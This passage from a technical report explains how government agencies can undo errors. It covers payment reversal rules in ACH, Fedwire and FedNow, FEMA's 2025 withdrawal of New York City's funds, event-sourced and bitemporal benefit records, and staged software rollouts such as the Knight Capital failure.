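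A person can lose the chance to buy a house because others relied on a wrong record, even if the agency that made it never contacted her. A tax office files a claim against the property of the wrong taxpayer, a bank finds it and refuses her mortgage, and the seller accepts another buyer. The tax office can withdraw the claim in a day, but the sale stands. It can still send a correction to everyone who received the claim, give her a letter to show to other lenders, and pay for her loss where the law allows. Similar harm follows when an agency lists a living person as dead. The Davies and Bjork ledger would have traced such dependencies inside one computer system. Between organizations, a realistic substitute is to list the recipients of each record and require them to check the source again before they refuse anyone anything.

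Lost time is harder to restore than money. If an immigration office mistakenly lets a man's work permit lapse for three weeks, his employer must take him off the schedule. The office can issue a new permit and backdate it so that the gap doesn't harm a later application, but backdating doesn't pay his lost wages or recover his job if the employer has filled it. A benefits agency can pay arrears, with interest if the law provides for it. It is better to keep the old status or payment in force until the person has had a chance to object, as some benefit programs already do for people who appeal in time. The government then pays some people who turn out not to qualify, and may have trouble recovering the money.

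A city that condemns 141 Elm Street but demolishes 114 has performed a real action in Gray's sense. It can pay for the house and its contents and shelter the family in the meantime, but it cannot replace the family's photographs. Nearly all the useful engineering for a physical act comes before it, and some has to happen at the site. A correction entered in the database at nine may not reach a crew that printed its work order at seven, so the crew needs a photograph to compare with the building and the authority to refuse the job.

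An agency can usually undo a notice's legal effect, but not its effect on the reader. Suppose it wrongly tells a woman that she obtained benefits by fraud and owes $4,000. It can withdraw the letter, cancel the debt and void the appeal deadline, but by then she may have borrowed money to pay or left the program. The correction has to identify the wrong letter, say plainly that she owes nothing, and explain how to get back anything she has paid. The agency should probably phone her as well, since people may not open another letter from an office that has just accused them of fraud. If she signed a repayment plan because of the letter, the agency should cancel it. If she left the program, it should ask before enrolling her again, because she may have made other arrangements. Brown and Patterson refused to deliver a message after its failure notice for the same reason.

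## Payment finality and reversal in ACH, Fedwire and Treasury disbursement, from 1989

A payment becomes final when the sender loses the right to cancel it, which happens at a different moment in each payment system. After that, a saga can no longer use canceling the bank instruction as a compensation, and the agency has to get the money back from whoever holds it.

The federal government pays most of its benefits through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves payments between bank accounts in batches. The Federal Reserve's Fedwire system moves large or urgent payments one at a time, and its FedNow service, which opened in 2023, moves smaller payments within seconds at any hour.

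### From the certifying officer to the bank account

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency restores a backup on a Friday and the software prepares a file that has already been sent, as in the earlier example of the noon payment file. The file holds 40,000 payments of $1,200 each, or $48 million in total.

Before the Treasury can pay, an official must certify the voucher, the document requesting payment. According to OpenJurist's *31 USC 3528*, this official is responsible for the facts in the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. The official must personally repay any payment that was wrong because of an inaccurate certificate, was prohibited by law, or was not owed by the government. One person is therefore liable for all 40,000 payments. No official could repay $48 million on a government salary, so the rule mainly serves as a reason to check the voucher carefully.

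Officials can ask for relief from this liability. The statute gives the decision to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. But according to training material from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Justice Department concluded in 1991 that this violated the separation of powers, and officials now have to petition their own agency. An official who certifies too much may owe the difference, but one who certifies $900 instead of $1,200 for 40,000 people has caused the Treasury no loss to repay, because section 3528 concerns money the government pays out.

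After the officer certifies the voucher, the Fiscal Service, the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, sends the file to the Federal Reserve, which sorts the payments by bank and passes them on. On the settlement date, the Federal Reserve moves the totals between the banks' accounts, and each bank credits its customers.

In the example, the agency's staff can pull the file until the officer certifies it at two on Friday afternoon. Between two and five they can still ask the Fiscal Service not to send it. At five the Fiscal Service transmits the file for settlement on Monday, and after that neither it nor the agency can count on stopping the payments, which reach 40,000 people on Monday morning. A recipient's bank can return a payment that it cannot post, for instance because the account has closed, but it has no reason to refuse a second $1,200 from the government, which could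 be arrears as far as the bank knows.

The Treasury's rule for federal ACH payments is part 210 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers nearly every entry (a single ACH payment or withdrawal) that an agency sends or receives, according to eCFR's *Federal Government Participation in the Automated Clearing House*. Under the text on FindLaw, the government has paid its debt ("full acquittance") when the recipient's account receives final credit, but the next paragraph lets the agency take some payments back.

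### ACH reversals and the five-day limit

An ACH reversal is a second entry that withdraws what the first one paid. Part 210 permits it for a "duplicate or erroneous entry". An agency must certify to the Fiscal Service that the reversal complies with the law on recovering the underlying payment, and must cover the recipient's bank against loss, up to the amount of the entry.

Nacha, the association that writes the ACH network's rules, defines an error more narrowly. According to the City of New York's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over one such reversal, the 2021 rules recognize a duplicate payment and a payment to the wrong recipient, in the wrong amount, or on the wrong date. Notes on the Crises' *ACH Amendments to Complaint in City of New York v. Trump* (2025), a memo by an anonymous researcher, also lists a payment to a former employee who has already received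 a check for the same money. A reversal for any other reason is improper.

The sender has five banking days after the settlement date to reverse an ACH payment. When it reverses a whole file, it must also act within 24 hours of discovering the error, according to training slides from Macha, a payments association. The sender must replace the original description with the word "REVERSAL" and keep the amount exactly the same. It must normally send a corrected file with the reversing file, but not when the error was a duplicate, since the first file was correct.

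The sender must also make a reasonable attempt to tell each recipient about the reversal, and the reason for it, by the day the reversal settles. For 40,000 people, that means text messages or emails, because a letter would arrive after the money had left their accounts.

A reversal succeeds only if the account still holds the money. The withdrawal generally goes through in full or not at all, so if an agency tries to reverse a $1,200 payment and the account holds only $1,100, the bank can send the reversal back unpaid. If the agency reverses 40,000 such payments and one account in ten holds less than $1,200, it recovers $43.2 million of the $48 million. The other 4,000 people still owe $4.8 million, but the agency has to collect it as ordinary overpayments, which usually means a notice and a chance to appeal for each person.

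Even a successful reversal can harm the recipient. If a woman has paid her rent out of the two deposits and has $1,250 left, a $1,200 reversal leaves her with $50 on the day her electricity bill is due.

### Benefits paid after a death

Part 210 gives agencies much longer to recover payments when the recipient has died. The agency sends the bank a notice of reclamation, demanding the return of benefits that arrived after the death. According to the Treasury Department (2005) edition of the rule, the agency must send the notice within 120 days of learning of the death and can generally reclaim payments going back six years.

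By accepting recurring federal benefits for its customers, the bank agrees that it may have to cover some or all of the loss. It can owe the full amount if it knew of the death, or would have known had it followed reasonable business practices. Otherwise, according to CustomsMobile's *Limited liability*, it first owes what is left in the account when the notice arrives. It may then owe a further sum, up to the total of the payments that arrived within 45 days of the death. EPCOR, a payments association, warns banks in *Don't Let the Reclamation Increases Freeze Your Institution This Winter* that the government must receive their complete answer within 60 days of the date on the notice.

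Suppose a woman dies on March 10, and $1,200 arrives on the first of April, May and June before the agency learns of her death. Her account holds $500 when the notice comes. The bank returns the $500, and the government tries to collect the other $3,100 from whoever withdrew it. If that fails, the bank owes up to $1,200 more, because only the April payment fell within the 45 days after her death. The government loses the remaining $1,900.

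The same network has one limit of five banking days and another of six years. The six-year limit is easier to justify because it applies to payments made after a recipient's death, when nobody entitled to the money is living on it. That reasoning fails if the death record is wrong, because a reclamation then takes money from a living person, who has to prove that she is alive while she has nothing to spend. An agency should therefore confirm a death from a second source before it starts a reclamation, at least when the account still shows ordinary card purchases and the bank can tell the agency about them.

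### Fedwire, FedNow and consent

Fedwire transfers follow a different body of law. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for the states that its drafters completed in 1989, governs transfers between banks. The Federal Reserve's Regulation J applies it, with changes, to Fedwire and more recently to FedNow. (Regulation J is part 210 of title 12, which is easy to confuse with the Treasury's part 210 of title 31.)

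Under Article 4A, a sender can cancel a payment order if the notice reaches the receiving bank in time for the bank to act before it accepts the order. Once the recipient's bank has accepted, the sender needs that bank's agreement unless the payment system's rules provide otherwise. The bank can agree only in a few cases, such as an unauthorized order, a duplicate, a payment to the wrong recipient or an overpayment. These are mostly the same mistakes that justify an ACH reversal, which the sender can make without the recipient's bank's agreement.

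A bank has little reason to agree to reverse a payment if its customer has spent the money, because Article 4A lets it recover from the customer only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. The sender must normally cover the bank's losses, and a bank will often want a written promise to do so before it debits the account.

Fedwire payments are accepted almost at once and become final when a Federal Reserve Bank credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment message, whichever happens first. FedNow is just as fast, including on nights and weekends, and the receiving bank must make the money available to its customer within seconds. A sender that has made a mistake can request a return, which the receiving bank must answer but may refuse.

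Recovering a payment can take years when it depends on the recipient's consent. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but wired them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned the money, while others kept about $500 million. Citibank lost in the trial court and did not win on appeal until September 2022. The lenders were sophisticated firms that the bank could identify within hours. A benefits agency trying to recover payments from 40,000 households would not have that advantage.

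### A $48 million duplicate, sent on a Friday

The table shows what happens to the duplicate file on each system. No agency would normally send 40,000 benefits by Fedwire, but the comparison shows how much the ability to reverse payments depends on the system used. The ACH file settles on Monday, so the agency has the right to reverse it until the end of the following Monday. The Fedwire and FedNow payments are final on Friday.

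| System | Monday | After five banking days | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | By right: the full $1,200 from each account that still holds it. By consent: the rest | By right: nothing. By consent: whatever banks and recipients agree to return | By right: nothing. By consent: the same, though more people have spent the money |
| Fedwire | By right: nothing. By consent: the banks may agree to cancel, since the payments are duplicates | By right: nothing. By consent: the same, with less left in the accounts | By right: nothing. By consent: mostly what recipients choose to repay |
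| FedNow | By right: nothing. By consent: each bank may grant or refuse a request for return | By right: nothing. By consent: the same, with less left in the accounts | By right: nothing. By consent: mostly what recipients choose to repay |

"By right" here means through the payment system, without asking anyone. The government keeps its legal claim to money it paid by mistake and can pursue it well beyond a month, one debtor at a time. If each case takes a clerk one hour, 40,000 cases take one person about 20 working years. The agency can also deduct the money from later benefits, so that people who did nothing wrong have to repay it. At $120 a month, a tenth of the benefit, that takes ten months.

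Seeking consent early is worthwhile because it can be easy to get. Many recipients would presumably agree to keep the second $1,200 as an advance on next month's payment, if the program's rules allow it, and that would spare them a withdrawal from their account.

The five-day limit is hard to meet because people who are overpaid often don't call the agency, as underpaid people do. An agency that compares its payments with its caseload once a month will discover the duplicate long after the right to reverse it has expired. The agency needs to make that comparison on the settlement date, by totaling each person's October payments and listing everyone with more than one regular payment.

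### FEMA's withdrawal from New York City's account

In February 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took back $80,481,861.42 it had paid New York City a week earlier. The money came from a program that Congress had funded, and it reimbursed the city for sheltering migrants whom federal authorities had released. According to the city, FEMA reviewed the supporting documents and approved the claim before sending the money through the ACH on February 4.

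On February 10 FEMA's acting administrator announced on social media that he had suspended such payments. Notes on the Crises describes a declaration by Mary Comans, then FEMA's chief financial officer, in which she said she spent the day recovering the money and reported at 5:29 that afternoon that she had arranged its return with the Treasury. FEMA dismissed her the next day, saying she had made the payments without her superiors' approval.

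The money left the city's account at 4:03 p.m. on February 11, close to the end of the fifth and last banking day. FEMA had given the city no notice. Lander (2025) said in *Statement from NYC Comptroller Lander on the Trump Administration's Illegal Reversal* that his staff discovered the withdrawal the following morning.

The two sides agree on most of the mechanism. According to the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), FEMA certified to the Treasury by telephone that the payment was improper. It then submitted a recovery request through the Treasury Check Information System, relying on the paragraph of part 210 that allows reversals. The two sides disagree about whether the payment was "erroneous". The government argues that FEMA paid in error because the Secretary of Homeland Security had put immigration-related grants on hold on January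 28. The city argues that FEMA paid the right recipient the right amount, once, and then changed its mind. Comans's declaration helps the city, since she recalled a February 5 meeting at which officials wanted payments to state and local governments to continue.

The city has the better textual argument about Nacha's definition, which covers mistakes in sending a payment, not mistakes in deciding to make one. The government can reply that part 210 uses the broader phrase "duplicate or erroneous entry" and that grant rules separately allow agencies to recover improper payments. But the grant rules also give the recipient notice and a chance to object, which a reversal on the last afternoon allowed does not.

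The records also disagreed. A week after the withdrawal, the city alleges, FEMA's grants system still showed the $80 million as paid. USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending, showed the city's remaining grant money at zero, while FEMA described the funds as temporarily withheld.

On March 5, 2025, Judge Jennifer Rearden refused to order the money's immediate return. She held that the city had not shown irreparable harm, Newsday reported. The government had told her that the funds remained set aside for the city until September 2029. In July 2025 it asked her to dismiss the case, arguing that a grant dispute over money belongs in the Court of Federal Claims and that FEMA had not made a final decision. As of July 8, 2026, the docket in *The City of New York v. Trump*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, showed no ruling on that request. In another case, a federal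 judge in Washington state held in May 2026 that ending the grant program was unlawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Violated Law When It Ended Migrant Aid Grants, Judge Rules* (2026). That decision concerned a terminated $4 million grant to the state and did not settle whether FEMA could use the ACH to take money back.

The dispute here was over the reversal itself, although engineers usually treat the power to reverse as a safeguard. The payment system can check the deadline and the amount, but as the government described the procedure, the only check on the reason was a certification by the agency that wanted the money.

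Software could check more before allowing a reversal. An agency reversing a duplicate should have to identify the first payment, and the system can confirm that both exist and match. For a wrong amount, the agency should have to enter the amount it originally approved, and for a wrong recipient, the intended one. A change of policy would fit none of these reasons, so FEMA would have had to use the grant procedure, with its notice and objections, or enter a false reason that an auditor could find later. The system could also notify the recipient before the withdrawal instead of leaving this to the sender. A day's notice would have given a city government time to go to court. It would also give an individual who received $48,000 instead of $480 time to empty the account, so a temporary hold on the disputed amount may work better than advance notice alone.

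### The end of most paper checks

A paper check gives an agency more time to stop a payment. If the agency mails a check on Friday, it may arrive on Wednesday, and the recipient may deposit it the Monday after. For those ten days the Treasury can cancel the check without taking money from anyone's account. Some recipients wait far longer to deposit a check, since a Treasury check is valid for a year.

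Executive Order 14247, which President Trump signed on March 25, 2025, told the Treasury to stop issuing paper checks for federal payments by September 30 that year, as far as the law allowed. It allowed exceptions, including for people without access to a bank account or electronic payments. Most federal payments were already electronic, so the order affected a minority of them.

For that minority, the time to cancel a payment before it arrives shrinks from a week or more to the day or two between the file's transmission and its settlement, or to nothing if the agency uses an instant service. After settlement, the agency still has five banking days to reverse the payment, but a reversal takes money out of an account that the recipient may already be drawing on. The order had good reasons, since checks are lost and stolen more often than direct deposits and cost more to send. But an agency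 that used to catch some mistakes while the checks were in the mail now has to catch them before it sends the file.

### Whether recipients can rely on the money

The argument for early finality is that people can spend what they receive. A pensioner can pay her rent on the first without her or her landlord worrying that the government might take the deposit back. If agencies could reverse a payment up to a month after making it, banks might hold back part of each deposit to protect themselves, which would hurt people with the smallest balances most. Cities also budget on the assumption that they can keep the payments they receive. New York had already spent the money for which FEMA reimbursed it, so the reversal left a shortfall in its accounts for a past year's costs.

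Supporters of longer reversal windows can point out that five banking days suit a company that checks its payroll weekly better than an agency that learns of errors from a monthly report. Missing the deadline also turns a simple withdrawal into thousands of debt cases, which are hard on the debtors too. Someone who loses $1,200 she received last week is usually better off than someone who learns two years later, after the money is gone, that she owes it.

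A longer window would allow more time for every reversal, including disputed ones. With 30 days instead of five, FEMA could have taken back a month of payments. Extending the window only for exact duplicates would avoid most of this problem, because a computer can verify a duplicate without an official having to judge whether the recipient deserved the money. Reversals would still fail whenever the account was empty.

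For regular benefits, the agency can gain time to catch errors without moving the payment date. It knows weeks ahead that it owes 1 million people $1,200 each on the first of the month. If it prepares the file five days early and holds it until the last safe moment, staff can compare it with the payments already made and cancel the whole file with one instruction. This does not work for emergency payments, because the agency cannot prepare them early.

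## Event sourcing and the correction of benefit records, from 2005

If nobody catches a wrong amount before the payment file goes out, the agency may pay it for months and then have to work out what it should have paid. An ordinary table makes this hard because each update overwrites the old amount. In the earlier example, the AI agent changed a woman's benefit from $1,200 to $900, and a clerk later changed it back. The table then holds no trace of the error, although the agency has sent her bank $900 three times.

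Event sourcing stores every change as a permanent entry and computes the current state from the entries. The software author Martin Fowler explained it in an online draft, *Event Sourcing* (2005), using a program that tracks ships. The simple version stores where each ship is now. The event-sourced version also stores each arrival and departure. Fowler conceded that a list of past movements is a small gain, since an ordinary log file would provide one. The larger gain comes from guaranteeing that only events change a ship's position, so the software can delete the positions and rebuild them from the events.

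Bookkeepers have long worked this way. An account balance is the sum of its entries, and a bookkeeper who finds a mistake adds a correcting entry. Accountants don't erase entries in the middle of their ledgers, as the software developer Greg Young points out in *Whoops, I Did It Again* (Leanpub).

### The log, the replay and the snapshot

When a clerk changes a payment in an event-sourced benefits system, the software checks the request and adds an event to the end of a log, with the date, the clerk's login and the reason. It then updates a table of current amounts, which the staff screens and the payment run read. In the version that Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* describes, the log is the system of record, and events are only added to it, never changed or removed.

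The software can compute the state at any moment by replaying the events up to that point. Replaying the whole log is slow, because an agency with 1 million recipients and 15 events a year for each adds 15 million events a year. The software therefore also saves snapshots, which are copies of the computed state. After a crash, it can load last night's snapshot and replay only the events since then. Replaying one person's events is quick even without a snapshot, since 20 years on a benefit would produce about 300 events.

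Fowler allows either the log or the table of current amounts to be the official record. For a benefits agency, the log is the better choice. If the table is official, an administrator can change it directly, and the log then no longer accounts for what the agency pays. If the log is official, the agency can also limit an AI agent's login to adding events. The agent can still add a wrong event, but it cannot erase the correct one before it.

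### Two dates for every fact

Even with a log of changes, agencies learn about most facts late. TDWI's *The Bitemporal Problem* (2026) gives the example of an address that changed on the first of the month, but nobody updated the system until the fifteenth. A bitemporal record stores both the date the fact became true and the date the agency recorded it.

Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, illustrated the need for both with a payroll. An employee earns $100 a day, and the office runs the payroll on February 25 at that rate. On March 15 it learns that his rate rose to $211 on February 15. If someone then asks for his rate on February 25, the correct answer is $211, but the office printed a check based on $100, and a tax inspector may want to know why. On April 4 the office learns that the new rate was actually $255. His rate for February 25 is therefore $100, $211 or $255, depending on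 whether the question is answered from what the office knew on February 25, March 15 or April 4.

With both dates, the agency can tell what was true on a given day and what it believed on that day. People may backdate when a fact became true, and often have to, but nobody has an honest reason to backdate when the agency recorded it. The software can therefore set the recording date itself and prevent anyone from changing it.

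The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard database language, added support for both dates. *Temporal Features in SQL:2011* (Kulkarni and Michels, 2012) describes these features. In a table, users can set the period when a fact applies, and the database can record the period when the row was current. If a clerk changes a rate for only part of the period when it applies, the database splits the row automatically. Database products have adopted these features unevenly, so buyers have to check which of the two periods a product supports.

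### One woman's record from January to May

Suppose the woman was awarded $1,200 a month from January 1. On February 26 the AI agent misapplied its rule and set her payment to $900 from March 1. Three short payments went out before a clerk found the error on May 20. Leaving aside the January and February payments, which were right, her log looks like this:

| Event | Recorded on | Effective from | What happened |
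|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 1 | January 1 | A clerk awards $1,200 a month |
| 2 | February 26 | March 1 | The AI agent sets the rate to $900 |
| 3 | March 1 | March 1 | The agency pays $900 |
| 4 | April 1 | April 1 | The agency pays $900 |
| 5 | May 1 | May 1 | The agency pays $900 |
| 6 | May 20 | March 1 | A clerk cancels event 2 |
| 7 | May 21 | May 21 | The agency pays $900 in arrears |

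Event 6 refers to event 2 and cancels it without deleting it. The software then replays her record without event 2. Event 1 now applies throughout, so the agency owed her $1,200 on the first of March, April and May, or $3,600 in total. The replay leaves events 3 to 5 unchanged because they record money that went to her bank. These payments total $2,700, so the agency still owes her $900 in arrears.

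If the agent made the same cut for 40,000 people, the arrears come to $36 million, and the agency should test the correction before it pays. Fowler's *Parallel Model* describes a way to do this. Staff copy the application, give the copy its own database and run the events there. They can then compare the results with those of the live system and check a few hundred cases by hand.

The replay needs only the events, but staff also want to look up her rate for any day without running one. A bitemporal table of rates holds the same history in four rows:

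| Monthly rate | Applies | In the agency's records |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | From January 1, no end date | January 1 to February 26 |
| $1,200 | January 1 to February 28 | Since February 26 |
| $900 | From March 1, no end date | February 26 to May 20 |
| $1,200 | From March 1, no end date | Since May 20 |

Someone who asks in June about April 15 can get three figures. The current row shows that the woman was entitled to $1,200. On April 15 the agency believed she was entitled to $900, and it had paid her $900 two weeks earlier. A landlord who turned her down in April because of her low income relied on the $900 entitlement recorded at the time. A food program may count the money when the agency owes it or when it arrives, depending on its rules, and the record contains both figures. An official hearing her complaint can see that the cut was the agency's mistake and which login made it.

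The agency could instead have added a $900 entry on May 21. Her total for the year would then be right, but a report on April would still give her the wrong rate. Redgate's *A Primer on Managing Data Bitemporally* describes a similar case, in which staff offset a wrong $4,500 transaction with an entry dated June 13. A report that ends on June 12 still contains the mistake, and a report on June 13 to 15 contains the correction but not the mistake. The solution is to separate recording from reporting, as TigerBeetle's *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026) recommends. The log keeps every entry as it came in, and the software computes each report from the log using the dates the reader specifies.

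### Where a replay gives the wrong answer

Replay depends on the software processing an old event today as it did at the time, which it may not do if the rules have changed.

Suppose a 2% increase takes effect on May 1 and raises the woman's rate to $1,224. The correct total for March to May is $3,624. If the software applies the current rule to all three months, it gets $3,672, which is $48 too much. Across 40,000 people the mistake would cost $1.92 million. The software therefore has to keep every version of a rule with the dates it applied, and look up the version for the month it is calculating, as Fowler suggests.

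A rule may also have been wrong from the start. If a programmer misread the law in March, the agency wants the replay to use the corrected rule, but it still needs the old version to explain the payments that went out. A court can create the same situation by deciding in July that the March rule was unlawful. The rules then also need two dates. Fowler calls this kind of logic very messy and advises programmers to avoid it unless they really need it. A benefits agency probably does, because courts and legislatures sometimes change what people were owed in the past. It can limit the mess by storing the version of the rule with each decision.

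Data from other agencies may also change before a replay. Suppose the benefits agency asked the tax office in March about the woman's earnings and the answer was zero. In April an employer filed late, so the same query in May returns $200. If the replay queries the tax office again, it combines two corrections, one in her favor and one perhaps against her, into a single figure that is hard to explain to her. Fowler recommends that the software store each answer and reuse it during a replay. Staff can then handle the $200 as a separate change, with its own notice and right to appeal. The same part of the software must also block outgoing messages during the replay, or it will mail the March letters again.

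Later decisions are the hardest to handle, because the people who made them relied on the wrong value. On April 10, say, a clerk gave the woman a $200 hardship payment because her income had fallen to $900. In the replay her income never fell, so an automatic recalculation would treat the $200 as an overpayment and deduct it from her arrears. But she needed the money because of the agency's own error, so the software should pass a decision like this to a person.

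After canceling an event, an agency can review the decisions that depended on it only if it knows which ones they were. Gray reported that the cost of a full ledger of dependencies deterred most people, but an agency can use a shorter list. It stores with each formal decision the numbers of the events that the decision relied on, so that canceling an event produces a list of decisions to review. That list covers only the agency's own decisions unless the agency also records who received the data.

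### Population and property registers in the Netherlands and Denmark

The Dutch register of persons, the BRP, stores history in this way. When a municipality first registers a resident, the address entry has separate groups of fields for when the address became valid and when the municipality recorded it, according to *Wijziging LO BRP 2024.Q2 W191 Aanvulling op W180 Oplossen verschillen BAG-BRP* (2024) from RvIG, the government office for identity data. The register's current specification, RvIG's *Logisch Ontwerp BRP* (2026), has separate procedures for corrections and for changes to the start of validity, and a service that lets agencies look up a person's past addresses.

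The specification also provides something close to a dependency list. An agency can place a mark on a person's record, and the register then automatically sends that agency any later changes. The register also logs which data it has supplied.

A correction can also hurt the person who asks for it. NVVB (2015), the Dutch association for civil registry staff, advised municipalities to warn people who ask to correct a date of birth or nationality. The corrected value goes to agencies that may have granted or refused something because of the old one. Passports and driver's licenses become invalid, and the person pays for new ones. NVVB (2018) later added that the immigration service receives an automatic notice and may consider withdrawing the person's right of residence. These risks are a good reason to have an official review the consequences of a correction before they take effect.

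Denmark at first required both the date of recording and the date of effect throughout its basic data, but later relaxed the rule. These data cover people, companies, addresses, properties, geography, water and climate, and the government distributes them through one platform, Datafordeleren. Version 1.0.0 of Datafordeleren's *Modelregler for grunddata*, the rules for designing these registers, required every type of record to have a history of both dates and to name who made each change. Version 2, which the program's steering group approved in March 2022, still requires the date of recording but only recommends the date of effect. According to the introduction to the Datafordeleren rules, the old requirement had confused the registers' owners and users, particularly where a register had no practical need for a history of effective dates.

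The Danish experience suggests a narrower rule. An agency needs both dates wherever it may have to recalculate a past decision, which includes nearly every field that affects a payment. It has little use for both in a table of office opening hours. Every record should still include the date of recording, because the software can fill it in automatically and nobody can reconstruct it later.

Users who keep their own copies of a register also need a way to apply corrections to them. Datafordeleren's introduction to its change notices (2026) explains that a bitemporal update changes the old row and adds a new one with the same register number. The platform therefore gives every row its own identifier, which the user's software can use to find the row to update.

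### Canada's Phoenix payroll

Payroll systems need the same ability. In *Why payroll systems are a pain to design*, Osherove recalls from his own work that a payroll system must be able to retrieve the January salary it had on record when it produced February's pay. Raises often arrive late, for example when a union and an employer sign a contract months after the old one expired, and the payroll office then has to recalculate every month in between.

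Canada's federal government introduced a payroll system called Phoenix in 2016, and it paid many employees too much, too little or nothing at all. The country's Auditor General reported in 2018 that the officials in charge had removed or postponed some planned functions, including the processing of requests for retroactive pay, to stay within the budget. Phoenix had many other problems, including too little testing and too few experienced pay staff, so a better record of past rates might not have prevented its failure. The case still shows that managers under pressure can treat retroactive recalculation as optional, although a payroll with late raises needs it from the first month.

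### Storage, old event formats, staff and personal data

Storage is the smallest cost. If each event takes one kilobyte, the example agency's 15 million new events a year take 15 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

Changes to the event format take more work. If events from 2026 have one field for income and the agency splits it into wages and pensions in 2030, the software must still be able to read the 2026 events in 2040. Programmers must either keep the old code or write code that translates old events whenever the software reads them. Rewriting the old events would be simpler but would defeat the purpose of the log. Archiving is a related difficulty. Denmark's national archive, Rigsarkivet (2020), found bitemporal data more cumbersome to preserve because the 1999 SQL standard it uses cannot express links between tables that include a period of time. It issued special instructions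 for agencies that hand over such data.

Staff have to learn to distinguish kinds of change that look the same on an ordinary screen. A municipal data standard from VNG Realisatie, part of the Dutch association of municipalities, has separate procedures for changing a current value, correcting it, recording a real change after a correction, and cancelling a value. If a clerk enters a correction as a change, the woman gets $1,200 from May 20 and no arrears. The screen should therefore show a plain question, such as "Was the old amount wrong, or has it changed?", and the software should select the procedure from the answer. Programmers have to adjust too. Fowler notes that many find it awkward to package every change as an event.

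A permanent log of people's incomes, addresses and illnesses conflicts with retention limits and the duty to erase, so the agency has to be able to destroy a person's encryption key here too. arc42's *Event Sourcing*, a page from a software architecture project, recommends a drill to confirm that the data is then unreadable in the log, the snapshots and the tables computed from the log. These tables are easy to forget because programmers often leave them unencrypted to speed up searches. Destroying a key also makes it impossible to replay that person's record, so an agency that needs its old spending totals has to save them separately.

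Some agencies do not need a full event log. According to arc42, an ordinary audit log is cheaper if the agency needs the history only to comply with the law. Fowler suggests storing a detailed trace of each calculation, which for the woman's March payment might contain the base rate of $1,200, the deduction of $300, and the name and version of the rule behind the deduction. Staff could use the trace to explain the $900 and to find everyone whose payment the same rule had cut. The trace would not show what the agency should have paid, so a benefits agency also needs both dates on its rates. A full event log makes most sense for an agency building a new payment system, because adding one to an old system is much harder.

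## Feature flags, canary releases and staged rollout, 2012 to 2024

A replay can work out what an agency owes 40,000 people, but it is better to find a fault when it has affected only 40. Software companies try to do this by releasing a change to a few users first, comparing the results, and withdrawing the change if the results look wrong. Much of current practice responds to two expensive failures, at a stock trading firm in 2012 and a security software company in 2024, in which withdrawing the change did not end the trouble.

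### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after it reused an old feature flag. A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off without installing new software. The program contains both the old code and the new, and the flag determines which one runs.

The SEC, the stock market regulator, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into small ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the whole order. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted filled shares and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to open on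 August 1, and reused the Power Peg flag to turn that code on.

Knight copied the new code to a few servers a day, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped once an order was filled. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

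Copying the code in stages gave Knight little protection, because a staged release tests a function only if people are using it at each stage. The exchange's program had not yet opened, so the new code had presumably handled no real orders of this kind before August 1.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Once trading began, senior staff saw shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so the flag started the old Power Peg code on those servers too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

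A benefits agency could make the same mistake by reusing a code in its case records. Suppose code 7 once meant "payment suspended", and a new version of the software uses it for people who prefer email to letters. If the agency goes back to the old version, the software will suspend payments to everyone who chose email.

Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, cites Knight Capital as a warning about unmanaged flags. He advises teams to remove, within a week or two, any flag that hides unfinished work. Some teams give each flag an expiry date, and the software's tests fail if the flag is still there after that date. He also recommends that "off" always mean the old behavior, so staff know which setting to return to in an emergency. Some flags should stay for years, such as a kill switch that turns off a nonessential function. An agency that uses an AI agent needs a kill switch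 for the agent's write access.

### Stages, a comparison and a stop rule

A canary release applies a change to a small share of cases and compares the results with the rest before extending it. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the cases that receive the change the canary and the rest the control, and explains why staff have to measure the two groups separately. If a new version handles 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which staff may mistake for normal variation.

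Google also warns against comparing results before and after a change, because the figures also change over time for other reasons. An agency that compared January's payments with December's would confuse the effect of its new software with that of the yearly increase.

Suppose a new version of the benefits software wrongly cuts 4% of the people it handles from $1,200 to $900 a month. A release in four stages limits the loss as follows:

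| People on the new version | Wrong cuts | Underpaid in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | $12,000 |
| 10,000 | 400 | $120,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | $12 million |

Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear. Google's minimum is the time the system takes to process one unit of work, which is a month for a monthly benefit. Reaching everyone therefore takes three months, and the agency must maintain both versions until then.

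The choice of measure matters more than the length of the stages. Google recommends using at most about a dozen measures, chosen for how well they show problems that users would notice. Server failures, the usual measure, would not reveal the fault here, because software can pay someone $900 instead of $1,200 without any technical error. A better measure is the share of people whose payment fell. If payments fall for 0.5% of people in an ordinary month, 1,000 canary cases should contain about five reductions, but the faulty version would produce about 45.

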